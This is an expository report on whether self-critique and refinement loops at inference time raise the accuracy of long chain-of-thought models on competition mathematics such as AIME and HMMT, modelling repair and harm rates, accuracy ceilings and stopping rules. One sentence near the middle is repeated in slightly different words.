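# Self-critique and refinement at inference time: whether they make long chain-of-thought models more accurate on hard mathematics

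## Long reasoning models and the critique-and-revise loop

Self-critique and refinement are methods for improving a language model's answers without further training. The model solves a problem, receives its own solution as input, critiques it, and then writes a new one. This takes more computation at inference time, which is when the model produces its answer. Researchers test these methods mostly on competition mathematics, where answers are hard to find but easy to check.

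Long chain-of-thought models are language models trained to write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. These models first write a *trace*, the long private reasoning with its false starts and recalculations, and then a *summary*, a short solution that contains the final answer. *Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents this as Q → T₀ ⊕ S₀, where Q is the question, T₀ is the trace and S₀ is the summary, from which a grader extracts the answer A₀.

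The reasoning trace contributes a great deal to accuracy. On Vals AI's leaderboard for *AIME*, an American school competition described below, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.4% with long reasoning switched on, using about 17,700 tokens per problem, and 76.9% with it switched off, using about 1,300.

Much of that length is checking. The model writes "wait" or "hmm", recomputes a step, and sometimes drops the whole approach. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, measured how much this checking helps small models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They collected 13,400 places where a model had written one of nine such expressions. From each place they generated eight continuations with the expression left in, and eight more in which the model could not use any of the nine. The difference in the share of right answers measures the effect of the check.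 Even the smallest models wrote these expressions often, but the benefit grew with model size, and it came mainly where some continuations were already reaching the right answer. Checking made reachable solutions more likely but seldom produced new ones. "Reachable" here means at least one success in eight tries, a test that a model with a 5% chance of success would fail about two times in three.

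When a model checks its work inside a trace, it is judging a half-finished argument with all its earlier thoughts in view. A separate round of self-critique comes later, when the model is told to judge a finished solution, usually without the trace that led to it. This could help because the model is no longer continuing the line of thought that went wrong, but it could also hurt because the solution may leave out the step that contained the mistake. The new solution normally comes with its own long trace, which includes more self-checking, so a rise in accuracy after a round might be partly due to the critique or might come simply from solving the problem a second time.

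### The loop, step by step

The procedure of Xu and colleagues is a good template for the rest:

1. **Solve.** From the question Q, write a trace T₀ and a summary S₀. This is round 0.
2. **Critique.** In round n, read Q and the previous summary Sₙ₋₁, and write a critique Cₙ that ends with a verdict on the previous answer.
3. **Refine.** With the question, the old summary and the critique in view, write a new trace Tₙ and a new summary Sₙ.
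4. **Stop or repeat.** If the verdict was "correct", return the old summary. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new one, until the number of rounds reaches a limit N.

A *round* is one pass through steps 2 and 3. In *self-critique*, the model writes a judgement of its earlier solution, and in *refinement*, it writes a new solution with the earlier one in view. No step uses an answer key, a calculator or a second model, so the verdict in step 4 is only as reliable as the model's ability to tell a right solution from a wrong one. The model may approve a wrong answer and end the loop with the error in place, or fault a right answer and rewrite it unnecessarily.

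Studies that report results for "refinement" often used rather different procedures. They differ most in what they return to the model, which can be the full trace, the summary or just the final answer. Xu and colleagues return only the summary to save space. Their smaller model wrote about 13,500 tokens in its first attempt at an AIME problem, and they capped the length at 32,768, so two old traces would leave under 6,000 tokens for new work. Returning only the final answer saves even more space but gives the model nothing to criticise, so it can only solve the problem again and compare answers.

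Prompts also differ. For models without special training, Xu and colleagues adapted a prompt that asks the model to critique each reasoning step, conclude "right" or "wrong", and write a new solution only if the conclusion is "wrong". In *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026), the critique and the revision are separate requests to the model. A looser prompt just shows the old answer and asks for a new one, so the model may not write a critique.

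Some loops stop when the model judges its answer correct, and others run a fixed number of rounds. A fixed number carries a greater risk of turning right answers into wrong ones, because even problems the model has already solved go through every round. Some researchers run the loop on an existing model, while others, such as Xu and colleagues, first train the model on examples of critique and revision. This training can also improve the model's first attempt (round 0). Comparing the trained model after three rounds with the untrained model's first attempt therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the loop, and the fairer baseline is the trained model's own first attempt.

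### The tests, and ways of counting a right answer

The standard test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America sets for strong high-school students. Each year has two versions with 15 problems each, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. According to Vals AI, the median entrant has historically solved between four and six of the 15. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on a full year's set of 30, so a two-point gain is less than one additional problem solved.

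The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is a similar contest with somewhat harder problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, a platform where they test models on mathematics. They used 33 problems from HMMT's February 2026 round, leaving out those unsuited to automatic marking, such as problems that ask for a proof. OlympiadBench is far larger, with 8,476 mathematics and physics problems from international and Chinese competitions and the Chinese college entrance examination, according to *MAS-OPD* (2026).

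At the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants must write complete proofs for six problems, each graded out of seven points. Epoch AI, a research group, rates AIME problems from 2 to 6 in difficulty and olympiad problems from 7 to 9 on the same scale. Proofs also have to be read to be graded, because, as Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, a solution can reach the right final answer and still contain hidden gaps or an incomplete case analysis. For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues had three language models grade every proof against a rubric and then reviewed the grades by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9% of the points, while the human reviewers gave them 47.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with 74.4% from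 the reviewers. GPT-5.4's grades for its own proofs were almost exactly right. Self-critique relies on the same skill, usually without a rubric, so these results suggest that some models check their own work much more reliably than others.

Models also give different answers on different runs, so there are several ways to score them. Suppose a model attempts three problems five times each:

| Problem | Right answer | Answers in five runs | Runs right | Most frequent answer |
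|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 5 of 5 | 70 (right) |
| B | 204 | 204, 96, 204, 311, 540 | 2 of 5 | 204 (right) |
| C | 25 | 18, 18, 25, 18, 40 | 1 of 5 | 18 (wrong) |

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single run is right. Here 8 of 15 runs succeed, so pass@1 is 53%. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs is right, and pass@5 in this example is 100%, because every problem has at least one success. With n runs of which c are right, the usual estimate for one problem is

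pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For problem C, pass@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. *Majority vote* takes the most frequent final answer as the model's answer, and scores two out of three, or 67%. The vote rescues problem B, where the wrong answers scatter, and makes things worse on problem C, where the model repeats the same mistake.

Pass@k measures how much accuracy could improve with better selection among runs, but a user can't obtain that accuracy without knowing which run is correct. The potential gain can be large. On 1,158 hard problems from several fields, Lee and colleagues report that the small open model Qwen3-8B had a pass@1 of 15.3% and a pass@8 of 34.2%. Epoch AI found the same pattern in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 69% on the four hardest AIME problems of that year but solved each of them at least once in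 four tries. A vote and a critique loop both turn several generations into one answer without an answer key, so the vote is the natural baseline for the loop.

A single run on 30 problems is a noisy measurement. In the worst case, where the model has an even chance on every problem, the score has a standard deviation of about 9 points from run to run. Averaging reduces this to about 3 points with the eight runs that Vals AI uses, and to a little over 2 with the 16 that Xu and colleagues use. Gains of a point or two from one round to the next are within that range, so they are believable only if several models or several tests show the same trend.

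### Where the strongest models stand

The leading models now answer nearly every question on these short-answer tests correctly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports a score of 100% on AIME 2025 without tools, up from 94% for GPT-5.1, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports 95% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Dekoninck and colleagues measured 97% for GPT-5.5 on both the 2026 AIME and the 2026 HMMT. They have retired both tests from their active suite, and Vals AI has stopped running AIME on new models.

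A model that scores 97% on AIME misses about one problem in 30, so a critique-and-revise loop could add at most three points. Most studies that track accuracy round by round used models with far more room to improve, either leading models of 2025 or small open ones. DeepSeek-R1 scores 74% on Vals AI's combined 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Xu and colleagues started from two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that scored 43.7% and 54.4% on AIME 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues think the old competitions are still useful for evaluating smaller models and measuring what a new method adds. I would treat the results as evidence about models of that strength, and be more cautious about extending them to a model that hardly ever gets an AIME problem wrong.

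Their results are evidence about models of that strength, and extending them to a model that rarely gets an AIME problem wrong requires further argument.

Proofs and research problems are now the hard cases for the strongest models, though even olympiad proofs are becoming easier for them. GPT-5.5 earned 98% of the points on the 2026 USAMO, whereas the best model available before the 2025 contest earned just under 5% on that year's paper. MathArena's active tests draw on recent research papers instead. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% on the October 2026 set of questions with a definite final answer, but only 35.8% when it had to write proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the Lean task, at 47.2%.

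Dekoninck and colleagues also tried a critique-and-revise loop on research material. They asked three models to prove false statements and allowed up to two rounds of critique and revision after the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8% and Step 3.5 Flash's from 7.1% to 27.8%, while GLM 5.1's barely changed, from 12.1% to 12.5%. The models usually failed by finding a flaw in their proof and trying to repair it instead of checking whether the statement was true, so even a correct critique could lead to another futile attempt.

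Researchers disagree about what the loop needs to be worth the computation. Some hold that showing a long chain-of-thought model its earlier answer and asking again is enough to raise accuracy, with no further training. Xu and colleagues are among those who think a model must first learn to write useful critiques, because long reasoning does not teach that skill. Others would use the same computation for independent attempts and a majority vote, so that mistakes in one attempt do not carry over to the next. The dispute is over whether the critiques locate errors, whether small and large models benefit similarly, and what happens with olympiad proofs, which have no final number to vote on.

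## Why accuracy rises, falls or levels off from round to round

A round of critique and refinement can change a model's accuracy in only two ways. It turns some wrong answers right, and it turns some right answers wrong. The *repair rate* is the share of wrong answers that one round turns right, and the *harm rate* is the share of right answers that it turns wrong. The net effect also depends on how many answers of each kind there were to begin with:

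change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × repair rate − accuracy × harm rate.

This arithmetic holds for any set of problems graded before and after a round. Suppose the repair rate is 10% and the harm rate is 2%. A model at 72% accuracy gains 2.8 points from repairs and loses 1.4 to harm, so it rises to 73.4%. At the same rates, a model at 95% gains only 0.5 points because it has few wrong answers left to repair, and it loses 1.9, so it falls to 93.6%.

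*REIN* (2026) reports rates of this size. A model trained to reflect on its drafts corrected 82 of 747 wrong ones (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 correct ones incorrect (0.9%).

A round raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than accuracy / (1 − accuracy) times the harm rate. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this factor climbs steeply, from 3 for a model at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 97%, GPT-5.5's score on the 2026 AIME, it is 32. A model at 95% with a harm rate above 5.3% would lose accuracy even if the round repaired every mistake.

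Accuracy before and after a round isn't enough to work out how often the round repairs wrong answers or makes right ones wrong. Reitich gives the example of a 2024 experiment by Jie Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the round could have repaired anywhere from none to all of them, while making between eight and 17 right answers wrong.

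The repair rate and the harm rate each depend on how often the model rejects a solution and how often the rewrite then changes whether it is right. Suppose a model rejects and rewrites 50% of its wrong solutions and 10% of its right ones, and keeps the rest. If a rewrite makes a wrong solution right 20% of the time, and a right one wrong equally often, the repair rate is 50% × 20% = 10% and the harm rate is 10% × 20% = 2%, as in the example above.

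### Counts from reasoning models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and harms for open models on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school-level arithmetic word problems. Two of the models had training in long reasoning:

| Model | Right before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers harmed | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,049 (79.5%) | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | 1,135 (86.1%) |
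| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1,220 (92.5%) | 27 of 99 (27.3%) | 31 of 1,220 (2.5%) | 1,216 (92.2%) |

The DeepSeek model changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones than the Phi model did, but it still gained 6.5 points because it had 270 wrong answers and corrected nearly half of them. To avoid losing accuracy, the Phi model had to correct wrong answers at about 12 times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected them at about 11 times that rate.

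Zhang's results for six other models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Phi-4 reasoning families fit the same pattern. Of all eight models, the three that started below 80% accuracy gained 4.7 to 6.5 points. The five that started above 87% ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.1.

These numbers are weak evidence about hard mathematics. GSM8K problems are far easier than AIME problems, and Zhang gave the Phi model only 1,024 tokens of reasoning per attempt before prompting it for an answer. The first trace hit that limit on 650 problems and the second on 546. Some of the "repairs" may therefore come from a second chance to finish the calculation, and some of the "harms" from a second trace that ran out of tokens.

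Unreadable answers cause a similar distortion. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) explains that a grader that can't extract an answer from the first attempt but can from the second will record a repair even if the model's reasoning hasn't improved. The Phi model had only two unreadable answers before revision and four after, but these small counts matter because the net loss was only four answers.

### What happens over many rounds

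To follow accuracy beyond one round, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, treat the loop as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Their chain has two states, "correct" and "incorrect". Write r for the repair rate, h for the harm rate and aₜ for the accuracy after round t. Right answers survive a round with probability 1 − h, and wrong ones become right with probability r, so

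aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − h) + (1 − aₜ)r = r + (1 − r − h)aₜ.

Accuracy stops moving when repairs and harms balance, which happens when (1 − a)r = ah. Solving for a gives the *ceiling*:

ceiling = r / (r + h).

Subtracting the ceiling from both sides of the equation for aₜ₊₁ gives

aₜ₊₁ − ceiling = (1 − r − h)(aₜ − ceiling).

Each round multiplies the distance to the ceiling by 1 − r − h. With r = 10% and h = 2%, the ceiling is 83.3% and the factor is 0.88, so the distance halves about every five and a half rounds:

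| Round | Model that starts at 72% | Model that starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 73.4% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 80.2% | 86.6% |
| 20 | 82.5% | 84.2% |

If the rates implied by Zhang's counts stayed the same in later rounds, accuracy would level off at about 92.0% for the DeepSeek model and 91.5% for the Phi model. The DeepSeek model started well below that level, so refinement would raise its accuracy, but the Phi model started a point above and would do best not to refine its answers at all.

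The ceiling on accuracy depends on the ratio of the repair rate to the harm rate, and accuracy approaches it faster when the sum of the two rates is larger. With a repair rate of 1% and a harm rate of 0.2%, the ceiling is again 83.3%, but accuracy takes 57 rounds to close half the gap. On very hard problems, where a model seldom finds the right answer, accuracy may barely improve over a few rounds even though the ceiling is high.

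Liu and colleagues emphasise that if repair is more likely than harm, most solutions will eventually be right. This follows from the formula, since r > h puts the ceiling above 50%. But whether accuracy rises or falls depends on where it starts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a repair rate of 2% and a harm rate of 1% would eventually raise its accuracy to 67%. The same rates would eventually lower its accuracy to 67% on a problem it already solves 95% of the time.

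The formula also gives a baseline for the loop. Suppose the model ignores its old solution and solves the problem from scratch, with a chance p of success. Its repair rate is then p and its harm rate is 1 − p, so its ceiling is p, the same as its starting accuracy. Such a model can repair many wrong answers without becoming more accurate. Accuracy improves only if the model treats right and wrong solutions differently, usually by leaving the right ones alone.

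Accuracy can also level off because the prompt discourages the model from changing its answers. Zhang instructed another model, OLMo-3-7B, to keep its old answer unless it found a concrete contradiction. The model had 533 right answers both before and after, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. This differs from a true ceiling, where individual answers keep changing but the changes cancel out.

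### The saturation law and how well it fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had already published the same curve for whole test sets:

Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀).

Acc₀ is the accuracy of the first attempt, Upp is the ceiling, and α is the factor that multiplies the gap to that ceiling each round. The "confidence level" CL is the share of right answers that stay right after a round, and the "critique score" CS is the share of wrong answers that become right. In this report's notation, CL = 1 − h and CS = r, so the formulas Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS become r / (r + h) and 1 − r − h, as in the Markov chain.

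To test the law, Yang and colleagues measured the two rates in a single round, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with the measured accuracy over five rounds. They tested only some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets. The prompt just asked the question again. In their plots, the measured accuracy stays close to the predicted curve and approaches the ceiling without passing it.

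That is encouraging, but the test was fairly lenient. Yang and colleagues give no numerical measure of the error. Over five rounds, many curves would look much the same if they had the right starting point and first step and then flattened. None of the eight models was a long chain-of-thought model.

In a more demanding experiment, Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct different mixtures of right and wrong initial answers, with starting accuracy ranging from 0% to 100%. The final accuracy was the same each time, as the law predicts. Adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt made the same model abandon more right answers on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point.

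If an outside check protects every right answer, the harm rate is zero and the ceiling is 100%. Without one, the ceilings in these experiments were modest. Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", which seems too strong, because the ceiling depends on the model, prompt and problems, and a model that judges its own work better will have a higher one.

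### Changing rates, memory and mixed difficulty

The law assumes that the two rates stay constant. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant over several rounds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But there is good reason to expect the rates for a whole test set to drift, even if the rates on each problem never change.

Suppose a model has 20 wrong answers. Each round has a 50% chance of repairing each of ten of them, the other ten can never be repaired, and the model never makes a right answer wrong. On average, the first round repairs five of the 20 (25%), the second repairs 2.5 of the remaining 15 (17%), and the third repairs 1.25 of the remaining 12.5 (10%). The rate falls because the answers that can't be repaired make up a growing share of those still wrong. Ten answers will stay wrong however many rounds are run, but someone who measured only the first round would predict that all 20 are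 eventually repaired.

Competition problems probably make this worse because they vary so much in difficulty. Liu and colleagues found that, on nine hard AIME problems, the share of right answers after many rounds ranged from zero to 80% from problem to problem. If the harm rate stays about the same, a ceiling extrapolated from one round on a contest like this is likely to be too high.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, raise another objection: a law with a single rate can't describe accuracy that peaks and then declines. They are right about the law, but mixed difficulty can produce a peak without any change in the underlying rates. Take two equally large groups of problems:

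- The first starts at 50% accuracy, with 40% repair and 10% harm, and so climbs quickly towards 80%.
- The second starts at 90%, with 5% repair and 5% harm, and so sinks slowly towards 50%.

Overall accuracy starts at 70%, rises to 77.7% after three rounds, drops to 72% by round ten, and ends near 65%. An experiment that stopped after three rounds would not show the decline.

Reitich tested how well pooled rates predict accuracy when the mix of problems changes. A model solved arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity with another model's worked solution in view. This wasn't self-critique, but the same identity applies. With the original mix of levels, the pooled rates predicted the new accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. When Reitich put all the weight on one level at a time, the average error rose to 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 for rates measured separately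 at each level. Rates measured on an easy contest therefore predict accuracy on a hard one poorly.

The chain also has no memory, so the chance that an answer changes depends only on whether it is currently right or wrong. But even if the loop returns only the latest summary and the model sees nothing earlier, wrong summaries differ in ways that affect the chance of repair. One may contain a slip in the last line, while another misreads the problem from the start. A wrong answer that has survived several critiques is more likely to be hard to repair, so its chance of repair is lower than average.

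Reitich checked this for a sequence of two different operations by comparing the measured two-step probabilities with those calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step. The average gap was between 0.02 and 0.06, depending on the sample, but the largest single gap was 0.13. Predictions based only on whether the intermediate answer was right were tolerably accurate on average but poor for some groups of problems. A loop that shows the model all its earlier attempts departs further from the assumption.

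### Why a vote can be right when most runs are wrong

The ceiling describes the accuracy of a single loop. A majority vote among the final answers from many loops on the same problem may be right even when the ceiling is well below 50%.

Suppose 35% of the runs end with the right answer, and the other 65% split evenly among five wrong answers at 13% each. With 64 runs, the right answer would get about 22 votes on average, against about eight for each wrong answer, and it would win about 98% of the time. A repair rate of 7% and a harm rate of 13% would produce this 35% ceiling, so the vote can succeed even when a round is almost twice as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one. Liu and colleagues saw something similar on an AIME 2025 problem, where the vote was correct even though only 20% of the final answers were right.

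The vote succeeds only because the wrong answers are scattered. If 40% of the runs agreed on one wrong answer, the correct answer would lose with 35%, and more runs would make that loss more certain. The two-state chain treats both cases the same because it puts all wrong answers into one state.

### When to stop

So far every problem has gone through every round. The calculation changes when the loop stops as soon as the model approves a solution.

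Requiring several approvals is a safeguard against accepting a wrong solution. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang's 2025 pipeline for olympiad proofs accepts a solution after five approvals in a row and gives up after ten rejections in a row. Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified version with no limit on rejections, in which the model keeps a solution that passes all five checks and otherwise rewrites it.

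Let F be the chance that a wrong solution passes all five checks, and let s be the chance that a rewrite after a rejection turns a wrong solution right. Liu and colleagues prove that if F ≥ s, a run that starts wrong ends right at most half the time. They solve the full chain, but there is a shorter proof. While the solution is wrong, each pass has three possible outcomes:

- The model accepts the wrong solution, with probability F.
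- The model rejects it and writes a right one, with probability (1 − F)s.
- The model rejects it and writes another wrong one, which puts the run back where it was.

The last outcome only causes delay. The chance that the run eventually gets a repair before it accepts a wrong solution is therefore

(1 − F)s / (F + (1 − F)s).

If s ≤ F, then (1 − F)s is at most F, and the fraction is at most one half. A run that starts wrong needs such a repair to end right, and it may lose the right answer afterwards, so its chance of ending right can't be higher than this.

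If the five checks are independent, F is the fifth power of the chance that a wrong solution passes one check. With s = 20%, the condition holds if the model approves at least 72% of its wrong solutions in each check. On a harder problem with s = 1%, 40% is enough.

Independence matters a great deal here. The table below applies Liu and colleagues' equations to the imaginary model from earlier. The model approves 50% of wrong solutions and 90% of right ones, and a rewrite changes a solution from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, 20% of the time. In the last row, 30% of wrong solutions contain an error that the model never detects, but the average approval rate for wrong solutions is still 50%.

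| Rule | Wrong solution accepted on one pass | Starts wrong, ends right | Final accuracy from 72% | Final accuracy from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval | 50% | 16% | 75% | 94% |
| Five independent approvals | 3% | 84% | 94% | 97% |
| Five approvals, some errors invisible | 30% | 29% | 74% | 88% |

If the checks are independent, the five-approval rule raises the weaker model's accuracy far above 83%, the ceiling for the loop that never stops. The benefit almost vanishes when errors are invisible, and the stronger model ends up seven points below its first-attempt accuracy. Five checks by the same model on the same text are unlikely to be independent. Wu and colleagues note that repeated checks may be correlated and consider a count of consecutive approvals an unreliable reason to stop.

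A longer loop also gives wrong solutions more chances to be accepted. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, describe how false acceptances accumulate as a model keeps revising against an imperfect checker. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, the checker approved a wrong answer at least once within five turns in 87.7% of the runs that began wrong. A better checking method cut this to 42.7%. If the turns were independent, approving a wrong answer about a third of the time on each turn would produce the higher figure.

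Wu and colleagues propose a stopping rule that weighs the verdict against the risk of a rewrite. Let b be the probability that the current solution is right, given all the checks so far. One more rewrite changes this probability by

(1 − b) × repair rate − b × harm rate,

which is the one-round identity applied to a single solution. The two rates now refer only to rounds in which the model actually rewrites. The rewrite is worthwhile as long as b is below repair / (repair + harm), so the formula for the ceiling now tells the loop when to stop.

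For the imaginary model, a rewrite fixes a wrong solution 20% of the time and breaks a correct one 20% of the time, so it should rewrite only when b, the probability that its current solution is correct, is below 50%. If it starts at 72% accuracy, one rejection lowers b to 34%, and it should rewrite. If it starts at 95%, one rejection lowers b only to 79%, and it should keep the solution. A second independent rejection lowers b to 43%, and it should then rewrite. The stronger model lost accuracy in the simple loop because it rewrote after one rejection instead of waiting for a second.

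On a deliberately difficult version of GSM8K, Wu and colleagues' rule scored 60.6 points higher than a loop that always ran five rounds of repair, while averaging 0.72 rounds. Much of this margin probably comes from avoiding a very destructive repair step, since the harm rate reached almost 94% in some of their experiments. The rule needs estimates of the repair and harm rates, which Wu and colleagues obtained from up to 300 labelled before-and-after pairs of rewritten solutions. If the checker approves right and wrong solutions about equally often, its verdicts provide almost no information, and errors in the estimates can make the rule continue when it should stop.

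Hegazy and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee instead. Their method uses past runs with known outcomes to set how high the checker's scores must be before the loop accepts a solution. For a loop that returns one solution, this keeps the chance of a false acceptance below a limit the user sets, even if the model adapts to the checker's earlier feedback. They tested the method on synthetic data and protein design. For mathematics, old competitions could supply the past runs, but the guarantee requires new runs to come from the same distribution, and a harder contest would break that condition.

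## The view that repeated rounds help without any training

Every stopping rule depends on a verdict, so a model that misjudges its own work will sometimes stop at the wrong round. Supporters of plain repetition avoid this by showing an existing model what it wrote and having it answer again for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the verdict. This can improve accuracy without good critiques or special training, as long as the model corrects more answers than it spoils.

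### Asking again with only the last answer in view

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, tested a very simple version called Multi-round Thinking. After each round, they discard the reasoning trace and keep only the answer. The next prompt contains the original question, a sentence stating the previous answer, and the request "please re-answer". It includes no hint about whether the answer was right and no request for a critique.

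They ran five long chain-of-thought models on AIME 2024, with 32 runs per problem:

| Model | Pass@1, round 0 | Pass@1, round 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 82.0% | +2.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.3% | 82.1% | +1.8 |
| AM-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.8% | 76.7% | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.0% | 75.1% | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.9% | 58.4% | +1.5 |

The average gain is 2.5 points, or about three-quarters of one problem. With 32 runs per problem, a score can have a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points, so any one of these gains could be luck. But all five models improved, and Tian and colleagues also tested them on MATH-500 (competition problems), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The second attempt scored higher than the first in 19 of the 20 comparisons, which would hardly ever happen by luck alone. The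 exception was DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, which stayed at 97.6%.

They continued with QwQ-32B for two more rounds:

| Round | Pass@1 on AIME 2024 | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3% | 13,566 |
| 1 | 82.1% | 9,608 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 8,630 |
| 3 | 83.1% | 8,655 |

The gains are 1.8, 0.7 and 0.3 points, each about 0.4 times the one before. If they kept shrinking at that rate, they would add up to 1.8 / (1 − 0.4) = 3.0 points, which puts the ceiling at 83.3%. The saturation law with this ceiling and a factor of 0.4 gives 82.1%, 82.8% and 83.1% for the three rounds, the same as the measured scores.

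This fit illustrates the law but does not test it. The curve has three adjustable numbers (the starting point, the ceiling and the factor), so it could fit four scores closely even if the law were wrong. The last two gains are also small enough to be noise. The fit implies that each round corrected about 50% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 10% of the right ones, but Tian and colleagues did not report these rates.

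It is unclear why a bare number would help, since a model that ignored it would be no more accurate than before. Tian and colleagues suggest that discarding the trace frees the model from its earlier reasoning, but that would not explain a gain over a first attempt, which also has no earlier reasoning behind it.

Another explanation is that the model may use its old answer as a check, stopping early when its new calculation agrees and reasoning for longer when it doesn't. The trace lengths are consistent with this. When QwQ-32B was right in both rounds, its second trace was much shorter than its first, and when it went from right to wrong, the second trace was longer. Two separate mistakes seldom lead to the same integer between 0 and 999, so a model that checked this way would keep right answers more often than wrong ones. Nobody has tested this explanation on these runs. A simpler possibility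 is that some first traces hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and the second round gave the model another chance to finish.

### Showing the model its whole solution

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, tested whether the model does better when given the old working as well as the old answer. They presented the previous summary neutrally, as an earlier attempt, and asked the model to solve the problem independently. They ran Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for ten rounds on the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT. The repair and harm rates below are averages over all ten rounds.

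| What the model sees from the previous round | Final accuracy | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt only) | 53.8% | – | – |
| A solution to a different problem | 50.6% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Its final answer | 59.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Its full solution | 63.6% | 3.8% | 2.0% |

Showing the model an unrelated solution serves as a control. The model still made ten more attempts at each problem, with extra text in the prompt, but accuracy fell by about three points. The gain therefore depends on seeing relevant earlier work, not only on solving the problem again.

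The final-answer condition, which is close to Multi-round Thinking, raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Its repair and harm rates are far below the 50% and 10% implied by the QwQ curve. The model and prompt were different, and averaging over ten rounds lowers the repair rate because the hardest problems stay wrong. Still, the gap is another reason not to rely heavily on the fit to the QwQ curve.

Showing the model its full solution roughly halved both rates. This gave the best result because the repair rate was almost twice the harm rate. A model that can follow its earlier derivation has less reason to change a correct answer.

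Wu, Wang and colleagues also tested the full-solution version on five contests with three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and contest, with average gains of 4.9 to 8.6 points per model. These scores may be noisier than they look. They are supposed to be averages over 12 runs, but 12 of the 15 final scores correspond to a whole number of solved problems, which is very unlikely for averages and would always happen with single runs or votes. The direction of the results is more convincing than the size of the gains.

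### Eighty rounds on the problems that voting could not solve

Liu and colleagues, whose Markov chain appeared in the previous section, make the most ambitious case for repeated rounds. They tested their method, Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning, on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the roughly 600-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528.

Each round calls the model twice. In the first call, the model checks its previous solution step by step and writes a short report ending in a verdict. In the second, it reads the report, including the verdict, which can influence the rewrite, and writes a corrected solution. It writes a new solution even when the verdict is "correct", so the loop continues regardless of the verdict.

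Of the 60 problems on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the model failed nine even with a majority vote over 128 independent attempts. Liu and colleagues ran 64 parallel chains on each of these nine, for up to 80 rounds. They then took the solutions from the last ten rounds of every chain, 640 in all, and held a vote among them. The vote was right on five of the nine:

| Problem | Right in 128 single attempts | Right in the last ten rounds | Final vote |
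|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon (2024) | 18.1% | 80.2% | Right |
| Circles packed in a triangle (2024) | 6.3% | 65.3% | Right |
| Rectangles in a 12-sided polygon (2024) | 0.6% | 0.2% | Wrong |
| Intersections of two graphs (2024) | 0% | 0% | Wrong |
| Sequence of fractions (2025) | 7.5% | 40.2% | Right |
| Regions of a divided disk (2025) | 7.5% | 20.0% | Right |
| Minimum of a function (2025) | 3.8% | 6.3% | Wrong |
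| Triples of integers (2025) | 0.6% | 0% | Wrong |
| Distances in a pentagon (2025) | 0% | 25.2% | Right |

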